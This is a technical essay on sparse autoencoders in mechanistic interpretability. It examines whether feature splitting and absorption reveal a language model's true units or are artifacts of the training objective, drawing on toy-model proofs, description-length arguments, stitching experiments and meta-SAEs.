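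Leask et al. agree with Till that the sparsity penalty leads SAEs to combine simpler features, and they suggest looking for canonical units with other methods. So one can accept their advice about width and still believe that the model has units of a fixed size.

Smith questions that belief, specifically the idea that a large enough catalogue of directions, each with one meaning that people can understand, would completely describe a model. Smith accepts that models represent many things as directions, but doubts that there is a natural list of simple concepts for those directions to match. For example, it is unclear whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". If the world isn't naturally divided into simple concepts, we have little reason to expect a model's features to be divided that way.

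A puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor makes it harder to say what the parts would be. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, applies it to the features that SAEs find. If "colour" is one part of the meaning of "red", removing it should leave another part. But whatever distinguishes red from the other colours can apply only to a colour, so it already seems to mean the same as "red". Dividing "greyhound" into "dog" and a remainder raises the same problem.

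Smith also objects that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it. While studying how small models handle relative clauses, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these latents appeared to have a more specific role on the texts that activated them most strongly. Smith argues that this doesn't make the specific description correct for the relative clauses, where the latents simply marked number. The same direction could then be general in one computation and specific in another.

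Some knowledge may not correspond to a direction. Smith borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of tacit representation, in which a system can behave as if it knew something without having a part that represents it. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a search through many possible continuations favours it. The program represents its choice somewhere, but it may have no component that represents the reason. A sparse autoencoder of any width would miss such knowledge because it only identifies directions.

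Even an explicit state may be hard to recognise. A variable that counts a loop's repetitions has a definite job in a program, but it need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Researchers usually interpret latents by looking at the texts that activate them, which would reveal little about such a counter.

In a reply to a comment on the essay, Smith explains that the strong hypothesis implies that any mechanism can be usefully broken down into directions with specific functions. A mechanism that is hard to describe this way would therefore be evidence against the hypothesis.

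Smith was working on SAEs at Google DeepMind at the time and hoped that the search for features would succeed. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and their team gave SAE research a lower priority. Nanda had also worked with Leask on the study of canonical units. The team's decision was about how useful SAEs are and left open whether models have fixed units.

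### The findings describe the tool

Dorrell (2026) concludes in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that feature splitting is likely not evidence against neural networks encoding hierarchies. In Dorrell's analysis, the classic training objective breaks up hierarchies by itself, and in the limit of a very wide dictionary it permits a separate latent for every datapoint.

One can put the argument in terms of probabilities. How strongly splitting counts for or against a general feature in the model depends on the ratio

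$$\frac{P(\text{splitting} \mid \text{the model has a general feature})}{P(\text{splitting} \mid \text{the model has no general feature})}$$

If an SAE would split the latent for "dog" in either case, this ratio is close to 1, and the split should hardly change anyone's opinion about the model. That holds whether they think the finest features are real or take splitting as a sign that the model has no fixed units. Dorrell builds on Till's account of why an SAE would learn combinations, but does not conclude that the model has simple features underneath. Dorrell writes that it remains unclear whether linear features and superposition accurately describe neural networks.

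Shi and colleagues similarly argue that the training objective can favour split latents even when the features that produced the data have no multi-scale structure.

The doubt remains even when reconstruction is good. Grindrod imagines printing each English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, and one could rebuild a large number of words from a shared stock of them, but the columns would have nothing to do with what the words mean. Grindrod grants that SAEs have an advantage over this procedure, because many of their latents make sense to people.

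Apollo Research's *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed* (2025) distinguishes "features of the activations", which help to explain statistical patterns in the activations, from "features of the model", which the model's own computations use. A method that uses only one layer's activations is likely to find features of the activations. For example, if texts about topology have something in common, their activations may form a cluster that an SAE can use, whether or not any later layer treats topology as a unit.

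### What each reading predicts

The readings imply different results for larger dictionaries. If Bricken and colleagues' conjecture is right, latents should split until they reach the finest features and then stop, unless some features are manifolds. Each split should also correspond to a difference in the model's predictions. If Till is right, larger dictionaries should contain more latents for combinations of features while still missing some rare features. The direction for "the" in mathematical prose, for example, should be close to a weighted sum of the directions for "the" and for mathematical prose. Peng and colleagues expect lost general latents to return. If no granularity is privileged, different widths should be best for different tasks, and no width should be complete. Dorrell's analysis implies that splitting can continue far beyond any units the model has.

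Till proposed a test that adds a penalty to the SAE's training objective on the absolute cosine similarity between each pair of decoder directions, which pushes them closer to right angles. If the model represents similar features with similar directions, the penalty should make reconstruction much worse. If its features are nearly at right angles, the penalty should affect reconstruction little and free latents for features that the ordinary SAE missed.

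A reader of Till's post tried a version of this on a one-layer model, using an SAE with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, at nearly the same L0. That is encouraging for Till, but the reader called the experiment quick and dirty and did not report whether the SAE had found any new features.

In Leask and colleagues' view, a new objective might produce a dictionary that is more useful for some purpose but still not canonical. If Dorrell is right, changing the objective should change the latents even in artificial data whose true features stay fixed.

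Interventions test the model more directly. If colour and shape are the model's units, removing the direction for "blue" should affect blue squares and blue circles in the same way, and adding the directions for "blue" and "square" should have the same effect as adding the SAE's direction for "blue square". If the finest features are the real ones, the feature for "the" in physics should have effects that no sum of the general directions for "the" and physics can reproduce. Smith's account suggests the result will depend on which computation the researcher examines. Dorrell's theory makes no prediction about interventions, because it describes what an SAE learns from activations and not what the model does with them.

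### Where the readings part

The disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. Does the training objective cause splitting and absorption by itself? If it does, neither finding is good evidence about the model's units without further tests. Bricken and colleagues need at least some of the splits to reflect distinctions that the model makes.
2. What do the additional latents in a larger dictionary represent? They could be parts of what a broad latent covered, features that the smaller SAE missed, or combinations of features that it already had. A single dictionary may well contain all three.
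3. Do the same features appear when researchers change the training method or repeat a run? Fixed units should come back under any method that is good enough to find them. If they don't, either the methods are still too poor or there is no fixed set to find.
4. Does the model use its features at one level of generality? A model might act on "greyhound", on "dog", or on each in different computations. In the last case, both could be functional units, and neither level of detail would be the right one for the whole model.

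## Whether the training objective causes splitting and absorption by itself

We can test whether training alone can produce absorption by giving an SAE data whose features are discrete by construction. Chanin and colleagues did this with four features, each either absent or present at strength 1. Each feature had its own direction in a 50-dimensional space, at right angles to the others, and an activation was the sum of the directions of the features present. The SAE had four latents, one for each feature.

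In the first run, the features occurred independently, feature 0 on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. The SAE recovered all four perfectly. Chanin and colleagues then let feature 1 occur only on inputs that also contained feature 0, just as "short" occurs only where "starts with S" does, and kept its frequency at 5%. The latent for feature 0 still had the right decoder direction, but it no longer fired when feature 1 was present. The decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 now combined features 0 and 1. Features 2 and 3, which still occurred independently, each kept a perfect latent.

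The four features were equally discrete in both runs. Changing only how they co-occurred was enough to produce a latent with the same kind of gap as the S latent in Gemma.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. Let $u$ and $v$ be orthogonal unit vectors for the parent and child features, and let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measure the degree of absorption. The parent latent has encoder row $u - \delta v$ and decoder direction $u$, and the child latent has encoder row $v$ and decoder direction $v + \delta u$. At $\delta = 0$ each latent represents one feature, and at $\delta = 1$ the child latent has fully absorbed the parent's direction.

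| Input | Parent latent | Child latent | Reconstruction | Sum of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone, $u$ | $1$ | $0$ | $u$ | $1$ |
| Parent and child, $u + v$ | $1 - \delta$ | $1$ | $(1-\delta)u + (v + \delta u) = u + v$ | $2 - \delta$ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes the solutions. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that parent and child occur together and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent occurs alone, the expected activity of the two latents is

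$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

In the toy model, $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. The expected activity is $0.05 \times 2 + 0.20 = 0.30$ without absorption and $0.05 \times 1 + 0.20 = 0.25$ with full absorption. It falls steadily as absorption increases, so gradient descent can keep lowering it until absorption is complete.

In the proof, the absorbing direction $v + \delta u$ has length $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, but researchers usually fix decoder directions at length one. With that constraint, the child latent has to be more active to compensate, and the expected activity at full absorption is $0.05 \times \sqrt{2} + 0.20$, or about 0.27. The reduction shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.03, but expected activity still falls at every step.

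The other assumptions matter more: the child never occurs without the parent, both always have the same strength, and no other feature interferes with them. The proof also compares only solutions in the family that $\delta$ describes. It shows that absorption beats the faithful solution, which is enough to show an incentive, but not that absorption is the best solution overall or that training will find it.

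Chanin and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in experiments. When they let the parent's strength vary a little (a variance of 0.1), the child latent could no longer supply exactly the right amount of the parent's direction, so the parent latent fired weakly as a correction. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent's activity was 0.22 instead of 1, and when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75 it didn't fire at all. In another run, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The parent latent's activity was then 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and 0.67 when it occurred with the child. They call this partial absorption, and SAEBench later broadened the absorption measure to cover this kind of case. The result suggests that absorption doesn't need a perfect hierarchy.

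Absorption can also occur without the L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a TopK SAE that could use two latents per input on average, on data with 12 features. Ten of these occurred independently, each on 15% of inputs. The parent occurred on 40% of inputs, and the child on 60% of the inputs that had the parent. Absorption still appeared, which is unsurprising because an input contains $10 \times 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14$ features on average, slightly more than the SAE's limit. If the child latent absorbs the parent's direction, the parent latent can stay off when the child is present, and the SAE needs only 1.90 latents on average. A higher limit might therefore remove the incentive for absorption, which would agree with what Peng and colleagues saw in embedding models, where the gaps in general latents disappeared once the smaller SAEs could use more latents per input.

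*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers another explanation for absorption. In its example, a hierarchy of dog breeds, one latent responds only to border collies and another to the remaining breeds. The paper proves that hierarchies give rise to such patterns as partial minima of the loss, points where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone brings no improvement. Training could settle at such a point even if a better solution existed elsewhere. So absorption may persist because it can lower the loss, and separately because training can get stuck there.

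### Why parent and child latents cannot both survive

Dorrell asks more generally what any optimal dictionary must look like, whatever the data. The analysis covers idealised dictionary learning, in which each activation gets the best possible sparse code instead of the one a fixed encoder computes. In this setting, Dorrell derives a condition that relates the directions of the latents to when they are off.

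For a pair of latents, the part of the condition that matters here is fairly simple. Take a latent for "dog" and a latent for "labrador", and let $\theta$ be the angle between their decoder directions. An optimal dictionary can contain both only if

$$1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \frac{\text{highest activity of "labrador" while "dog" is off}}{\text{average activity of "labrador"}}$$

This condition requires the labrador latent to fire at least sometimes while the dog latent is off, and to fire more strongly the more the two directions differ. But every labrador is a dog, so the labrador latent is always off when the dog latent is off, and the right-hand side is zero. Then $\cos\theta$ must be 1, so the two directions coincide and the latents are no longer a parent and a child. A faithful pair of latents is therefore never optimal, however the model arranges the two features.

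The reason is essentially the one in Chanin and colleagues' proof. Suppose we add a small amount $\delta$ of the dog direction to the labrador latent's decoder and turn the dog latent down to match whenever a labrador is present. For each unit of labrador activity, the dog latent's activity falls by $\delta$. The labrador latent's decoder direction gets longer by about $\delta\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions, so scaling it back to its fixed length raises the labrador latent's activity by about that much. The net saving in activity is $\delta(1 - \cos\theta)$, which is positive unless the directions already coincide. If "labrador" sometimes fired without "dog", the change would cause reconstruction error in those cases, because the dog latent would already be at zero and couldn't go lower to cancel the extra dog direction.

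Latents that never fire together meet the condition much more easily. Dorrell shows that a set of mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", meets it as long as their directions are at right angles and some inputs belong to none of them. Splitting turns a hierarchy into such a set by replacing "dog" with one latent per breed. Absorption also produces such a set, but it keeps the dog latent, which comes to mean "a dog of any breed without its own latent". Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting with one catch-all category.

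Dorrell also derives a condition on what an optimal dictionary can leave out. If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal dog latent still includes some of the labrador direction, even if the two features are orthogonal in the model. The broad latent of a small SAE therefore doesn't cleanly represent the general feature that later splits.

To see whether real SAEs satisfy the condition, Dorrell tested one with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with ordinary web text. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of a sample of 65,024 tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs among them violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% raised the totals to 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again without a violation.

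To check whether the test could fail, Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations it had not been trained on. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French Wikipedia, it is active so widely that it fires whenever a latent for "as" and "like" does. This makes it that latent's parent, a relationship the two do not have on web text. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces became the parent of a latent that responds to islands and beaches on web text. Activations from some other layers of GPT-2 also produced violations. There were none at layers 7 and 9, which are next to the layer the SAE was trained on, but there were 22 at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4.

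This pattern fits the theory, since strict hierarchies between latents are absent where training could remove them and appear where it could not. The support is weaker than one might expect from 14 million pairs, because, as Dorrell notes, a single token on which the child fires without the parent can be enough for a pair to pass. Suppose "labrador" has strength 1 on 5% of tokens, so its average activity is 0.05. One token at full strength with "dog" off makes the right-hand side of the condition 20, while the left-hand side is never more than 2. Real latents are noisy, so many pairs that a person would call parent and child may pass because of a few stray tokens. A pair that passes can also show partial absorption, as the latents in Chanin and colleagues' run with a 95% overlap would.

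### Why splitting has no natural end

Hierarchies explain why narrower latents replace a broad one, but not how far this process can go. According to Dorrell, it can continue in the ideal case until each data point has its own latent.

The argument depends only on the L1 penalty and some geometry. In Till's example, two latents at right angles, each active at strength 1, have a total activity of 2, while a single latent aligned with their sum gives the same reconstruction with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A single latent never needs more activity than the latents it replaces, because the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. The difference grows with the number of latents. Forty latents at right angles, each active at strength 1, have a total activity of 40, while one latent aligned with their sum needs only $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3. If the dictionary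 is large enough, the L1 penalty is lowest when every data point has its own latent.

Data points can share a latent, using it at different strengths, if they lie in the same direction from the constant vector that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. Points within a distance $\lambda$ of this vector need no latent. Dorrell finds that the number of distinct directions among the remaining points determines how wide a dictionary can get before more latents stop helping.

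That number has little to do with how many features the model has. Ten features that can each be on or off produce up to 1,023 different non-zero activations, and if their strengths also vary, the number of possible directions is unlimited. In the example with three colours and three shapes, splitting would end at nine latents because there are nine colour-shape combinations to represent. Someone who assumed that splitting ends at the real units would count nine, although the model has six.

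The argument also never assumes that the data consist of discrete features. It would work just as well for a featureless cloud of points.

An actual SAE can't always keep splitting latents until each data point has its own, even with unlimited width. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* explains that a ReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. The latent can single out a set of points only if such a boundary separates them from all the others, so a data point surrounded by others can't have its own latent. It is unclear how much this restricts SAEs in practice, since relatively few points may be surrounded in this way in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

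### Description length as a stopping rule

If the usual objective has no good place to stop, another one might. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to choose the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations at a given accuracy. They imagine sending the activations to a friend who has the decoder. For each active latent one has to send its number in the dictionary, which takes $\log_2 m$ bits for a dictionary of $m$ latents, and its strength, which takes some number of bits $B$. The length per token is then at most about

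$$\text{L0} \times (B + \log_2 m)$$

A wider dictionary usually lowers the L0 but makes each latent more expensive to name. Somewhere in between there should be a minimum.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare an ordinary SAE with two extremes for layer 8 of GPT-2. The SAE has about 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, and with $B = 7$ it needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations takes 5,376 bits. They give 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, but this looks like a slip. It multiplies two terms that their formula adds, and adding them gives about 2,006. The ordinary SAE still needs the fewest bits, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favors the SAE because it captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two are exact.

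The comparison also depends on whether the bits needed to send the dictionary are counted. A dictionary for a particular sample of a billion tokens needs only a billion entries, one per token. Naming an entry takes 30 bits, so the formula would give 37 bits per token, and the absurd dictionary would win by a wide margin. It loses only if the bits for sending the dictionary are counted too, because sending one entry per token takes as many bits as sending the raw activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues include these bits in their definition but drop them from the estimate, on the ground that their number doesn't grow with the amount of data. It does grow if the dictionary gains entries as data is added.

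Their experiment on small images of handwritten digits is more convincing. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the widest had latents that looked like whole digits from the data, and the narrowest had latents for small fragments or vague patterns. The one with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes, which many digits share.

The rule also determines when a combination of features should get its own latent. Suppose features A and B can each be on or off. An SAE can use two latents, or it can use three that never fire together, one each for A alone, B alone, and both. The three-latent code always has the lower L0, but it gives a shorter description only if A and B occur together often enough. If each occurs on 10% of inputs and they are independent, the two-latent code takes 0.938 bits per input and the three-latent code takes 0.954. If each still occurs on 10% of inputs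 but they occur together on 8%, the two-latent code still takes 0.938 bits, while the three-latent code takes only 0.685.

Absorption is harder to prevent in this way. With the frequencies from the toy model (25% for the parent and 5% for the child), separate latents for parent and child take 1.098 bits per input. The absorbed version, which has a gap in the parent latent's firing, is again shorter, at 1.008 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that a code designed for hierarchies does better than either. It first sends whether the parent is present, and sends whether the child is present only if the parent is, which takes 0.992 bits here. But ordinary SAEs don't use such a code, so choosing among them by description length would still favour absorption.

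Even a perfect version of the rule would find only the most compact vocabulary for describing a set of activations, and the model might not compute with that vocabulary. Ayonrinde and colleagues do not claim that their latents are the true factors behind the data.

### A boundary that moves with the penalty

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when an SAE should learn a general latent instead of several specific ones. They call the general solution "absorption", but Chanin and colleagues use that term for a different effect, in which a specific latent takes on the direction of a general one and the general latent stops activating. In HiPACE, one latent for "fruit" replaces the specific latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear", which is closer to the reverse of splitting.

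In their model, each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$. The part $v$ is common to the whole family, $r_i$ is peculiar to the child, and $\alpha$ is the size of the peculiar part. All these directions have length one and are at right angles. The penalty is $\lambda$ for each active latent. If $k$ children are present, an SAE with one latent per child reconstructs the activation exactly and pays $\lambda k$. An SAE with a single latent for $v$ pays only $\lambda$, but misses the peculiar parts and so has an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The general latent is cheaper when

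$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With three children present and $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is at $\lambda = 0.375$. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the loss is 0.90 with the specific latents and 1.05 with the general one. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it is 1.50 with the specific latents and 1.25 with the general one. From the same data, a researcher would therefore report three narrow units at $\lambda = 0.3$ and one broad unit at $\lambda = 0.5$.

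Zhang and colleagues checked the boundary on artificial data and found it within 15% of the prediction in all 30 settings. This check compares the losses of the same two solutions they used to derive the formula, so it mostly confirms the algebra and the averaging over inputs. Trained TopK SAEs, which are a better test, switched at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The four misses were all in the largest families, where the dictionaries kept general and specific directions together.

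The evidence from a real model is mixed. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a prediction that, in Pythia-160M, the estimated boundary would have a correlation of –0.6 or lower with the share of a family's words on which the same latent was the most active. The correlation was +0.41, which they traced to differences in family size. They then used 50 families of words to develop a different measure, based on decoder directions. With the procedure fixed, the new measure gave correlations of –0.61 at layer 6 and –0.91 at layer 11 on families they hadn't used before. This is a fair test of the new measure, but it covers one small model, and it uses family size where the formula requires the number of children actually present.

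### Where trained SAEs depart from the ideal

Most of these results concern the best possible solutions, which an SAE may not reach in training. One obstacle is the encoder. Dorrell notes that an ordinary encoder can compute the ideal code if all the decoder directions are at right angles, which allows at most as many latents as the space has dimensions. If the directions may also point away from each other, the limit is twice as high. For GPT-2 small, these limits are 768 and 1,536 latents, far fewer than the 24,576 in the SAE that Dorrell tested. Beyond the limit, the encoder's code generally differs from the ideal one.

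Training can also produce an entirely different outcome. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained SAEs on 256 discrete features packed into 64 dimensions. The features were grouped into 128 pairs, and a chosen fraction of the pairs were nested, meaning that one feature could occur only with the other. Theory for the simplest case, with two features, implies that the optimum merges a nested pair. Plascencia followed a protocol from a research agenda on when recovery of the features gives way to merging, for example as the fraction of nested pairs increases.

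None of 200 runs produced full recovery or merging. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but most of their latents resembled no true feature. The median cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was between about 0.47 and 0.73, below the 0.95 that Plascencia required for a match. The codes had 10 to 28 times the true density of active entries. Doubling the length of training changed almost nothing in the setting where Plascencia tried it. Another 3,300 runs with the more usual training method, covering every planned combination of settings, also produced neither outcome.

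Plascencia's SAEs failed even when no features were nested, so hierarchy wasn't the cause. The data were much harder than Chanin and colleagues' toy model, which had four features in 50 dimensions and no superposition. Without nesting, Plascencia's inputs contained about eight features on average, in a space four times too small to keep all the features at right angles. The SAEs also used the plain L1 design without the additions people often use in practice. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of 128 features in other artificial data at a suitable sparsity, so the outcome evidently depends a good deal on the setting.

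This weakens the claim that splitting and absorption must occur in every trained SAE because they are optimal. But it gives no more reason to trust latents as a guide to the model's units. Plascencia's features were fully discrete, and a researcher still could have learned almost nothing about them from the SAEs' latents.

### How much the findings can tell us about the model

Splitting is evidence for or against discrete units only if it is more likely in one kind of model than the other. We should expect splitting in a model with discrete units, at least when some features imply others or often occur together. We should also expect it in a model without them, because the wide-dictionary argument applies to any cloud of points. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of seeing splits is 95% if the model has discrete units and 99% if it has none. Someone who thought discrete units were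 50% likely should lower that to 49% after seeing splits. Other figures would also change the estimate little, as long as both are high.

Splitting and absorption are weak evidence largely because they were so likely to turn up. The opposite finding would have been far more informative. If broad latents had survived unchanged and without gaps in dictionaries of every width, despite a strong sparsity penalty, that would have been surprising on any of the accounts above, and we would have had to explain it in terms of the model.

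Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a model in which splitting would be much stronger evidence about whether a feature is discrete. In this model, a discrete feature needs exactly one latent. The loss from that feature is 1 without a latent and $\lambda$ with one, and a second latent does not reduce it further. As the SAE grows, the extra latents therefore go to rarer and rarer features. For a feature with a continuous range of values, extra latents can keep reducing the loss. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points on a circle, the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew into the dozens, with each covering a shorter arc. In one simulation, a single continuous feature among discrete ones took up so many of an SAE's 100 million latents that the SAE represented only 3 million features.

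If this model were right, a latent that keeps splitting would be good evidence for a continuous feature. But the model assumes that each latent responds to only one feature, which excludes latents for combinations of features, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption violates this assumption. Once an SAE can have a latent for "blue square", discrete features also produce more latents than there are features. A continuous feature may also split very little, so a lack of splitting isn't good evidence that a feature is discrete. When the points on the circle could also vary in their distance from the centre, the SAEs soon stopped dividing it up.

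The training objective makes narrower latents likely, but it gives no reason to expect effects that match a quirk of the tokeniser, as those of the base64 latents did. That match is therefore still informative. The ablation in the case of "short" is also informative, and it counts somewhat in favour of a general feature for words that start with S. The gap in the S latent is less informative because it could have arisen in many ways.

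The cosine similarities between the new latents may also help distinguish a continuous feature from combinations of features. If 24 latents divide a circle evenly, neighbours are 15 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.97. Two latents for combinations of two equally strong features, such as "blue square" and "blue circle", share one feature, and their similarity is 0.5 if the component features are at right angles. Very close neighbours would therefore suggest a continuous feature, and moderately close ones would suggest combinations. The distinction is less clear for combinations of many features, since two that share nine out of ten have a similarity of 0.9. Michaud and colleagues examined such similarities in SAEs for language and vision models and found some differences, but they leave open whether real SAEs use their latents in this way.

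A more direct approach would be to build artificial data with known discrete features, match their frequencies and co-occurrences to those in real text as closely as possible, and train the same kind of SAE on both. Only differences between the two results would then need to be explained by the model. The match could never be exact, because it requires assumptions about what the model's features are. Still, if absorption rates in the artificial data rose with width and sparsity as they do in Gemma, those trends would give no reason to doubt that Gemma has discrete features. Changing the training objective offers a similar check. Interventions avoid the problem, because their results depend on what the model does with a direction, not on how efficiently an SAE can encode it.

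## Whether larger dictionaries find parts, new features or combinations

Leask and colleagues devised two methods to find out what the extra latents in a larger dictionary represent. One moves latents between SAEs of different widths, and the other tries to break single latents into simpler ones.

### Stitching latents into a smaller SAE

Because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum of its latents' contributions, researchers can take one latent from a larger SAE and add its contribution to the reconstruction of a smaller one trained on the same activations. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. A latent that lowers the reconstruction error supplies something the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. A latent that raises the error duplicates content the smaller SAE already represented, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

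Suppose the activation for a blue square is $u + v$, where $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors for "blue" and "square", and the smaller SAE reconstructs only $u$. The squared error is 1. Adding a latent that contributes $v$ lowers the error to 0, while adding one that contributes $u$ again makes the reconstruction $2u$ and raises the error to 2. A latent that repeats $u$ can help only if it replaces the smaller SAE's latent for blue.

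For this reason, Leask and colleagues swap reconstruction latents in groups. They link two latents from different SAEs if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is above a threshold, and exchange each linked group as a whole. Testing every combination would take too long, so they also use the threshold to classify the larger SAE's latents, counting a latent as novel if no latent in the smaller SAE is similar enough to it.

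They applied the method to their eight GPT-2 SAEs and to two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after looking at how well similarity predicted the change in error.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher where this latent fires than where it doesn't, while the larger SAE's error is only 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 latents to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is about 18% lower than the smaller SAE's original error, so new content seems to account for roughly half of the improvement.

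Chance differences between training runs can't explain so many novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a counterpart above the threshold, against 57% in this case.

The novel latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete, so larger ones do more than describe the same content in finer detail. This incompleteness isn't evidence against a fixed set of features. Bricken and colleagues expect small dictionaries to lack true features, and so do Peng and colleagues.

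The links between reconstruction latents are more informative about what those features might be. In ordinary splitting, one latent in the smaller SAE is similar to several in the larger one. Leask and colleagues also found latents in the larger SAE that were similar to several in the smaller one, as expected on Till's account, since a latent for "blue square" should resemble both "blue" and "square".

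The threshold probably causes some of these combinations to be counted as novel. If "blue" and "square" are orthogonal and equally strong, their combination has a similarity of 0.71 with each, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent in GPT-2. A combination of three such features has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE had all three. Leask and colleagues checked the thresholds against changes in error for the two narrowest GPT-2 SAEs and for the Gemma pair, and latents below the threshold tended to lower the error. The problem could be worse among the widest GPT-2 dictionaries, where combinations should be most common.

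### Rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

A much larger model also provides evidence that dictionaries are incomplete. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They saw ordinary splitting, such as a latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE that became two in the mid-sized SAE and eleven in the largest. Near these latents, the two larger SAEs also had a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest SAE.

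To measure the dictionaries' coverage, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a concept's name and took the five latents most active on the last token. A language model described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description identified the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

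Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in text. Chemical elements that were mentioned often nearly always had one, while rarely mentioned elements had one only in the larger dictionaries or not at all. Cities, animals and foods followed a similar pattern. In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that still fire). The largest SAE had only about 12 million live latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents to have an even chance.

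The naming test can't establish that a newly found element is a feature the smaller dictionary had missed. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. If a small SAE already has both, a dedicated latent for the city in a larger SAE adds a combination but no new content. Stitching could distinguish such combinations from missed features.

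The frequency rule also fits several interpretations. An SAE that learned true features one by one, starting with the most common, would follow it, but an SAE that learned combinations in order of frequency might too. The boroughs are better evidence that a dictionary of 34 million latents can lack a concept the model has, because the model knew all of them, including those without a latent.

### Breaking latents down with a meta-SAE

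To test whether latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, for the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, and it reconstructed each direction from about four meta-latents. Each meta-latent was therefore used for about 85 directions on average, so the meta-SAE had to learn components that many latents share.

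The meta-SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It split a latent for rugby into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R. The meta-latents for the Android operating system latent included one for Californian cities.

Leask and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini describe the latents and meta-latents. They then showed it the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and of five latents, and asked which of the five matched. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so the result mainly shows that the meta-latents are on the right topic, not that they would be enough to distinguish Einstein from another famous German physicist.

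The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. So the general latents of a small dictionary reappear as shared components of the narrow latents in a large one.

None of this settles whether the Einstein latent is composite in the model. A meta-SAE is an SAE, so it approximates each decoder direction as a sparse sum whether or not the direction is one. It also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. For a direction of length one, the unexplained part would have a length of about 0.67, nearly as long as the explained part (about 0.74). Whatever makes the latent specific to Einstein may well be in the unexplained part.

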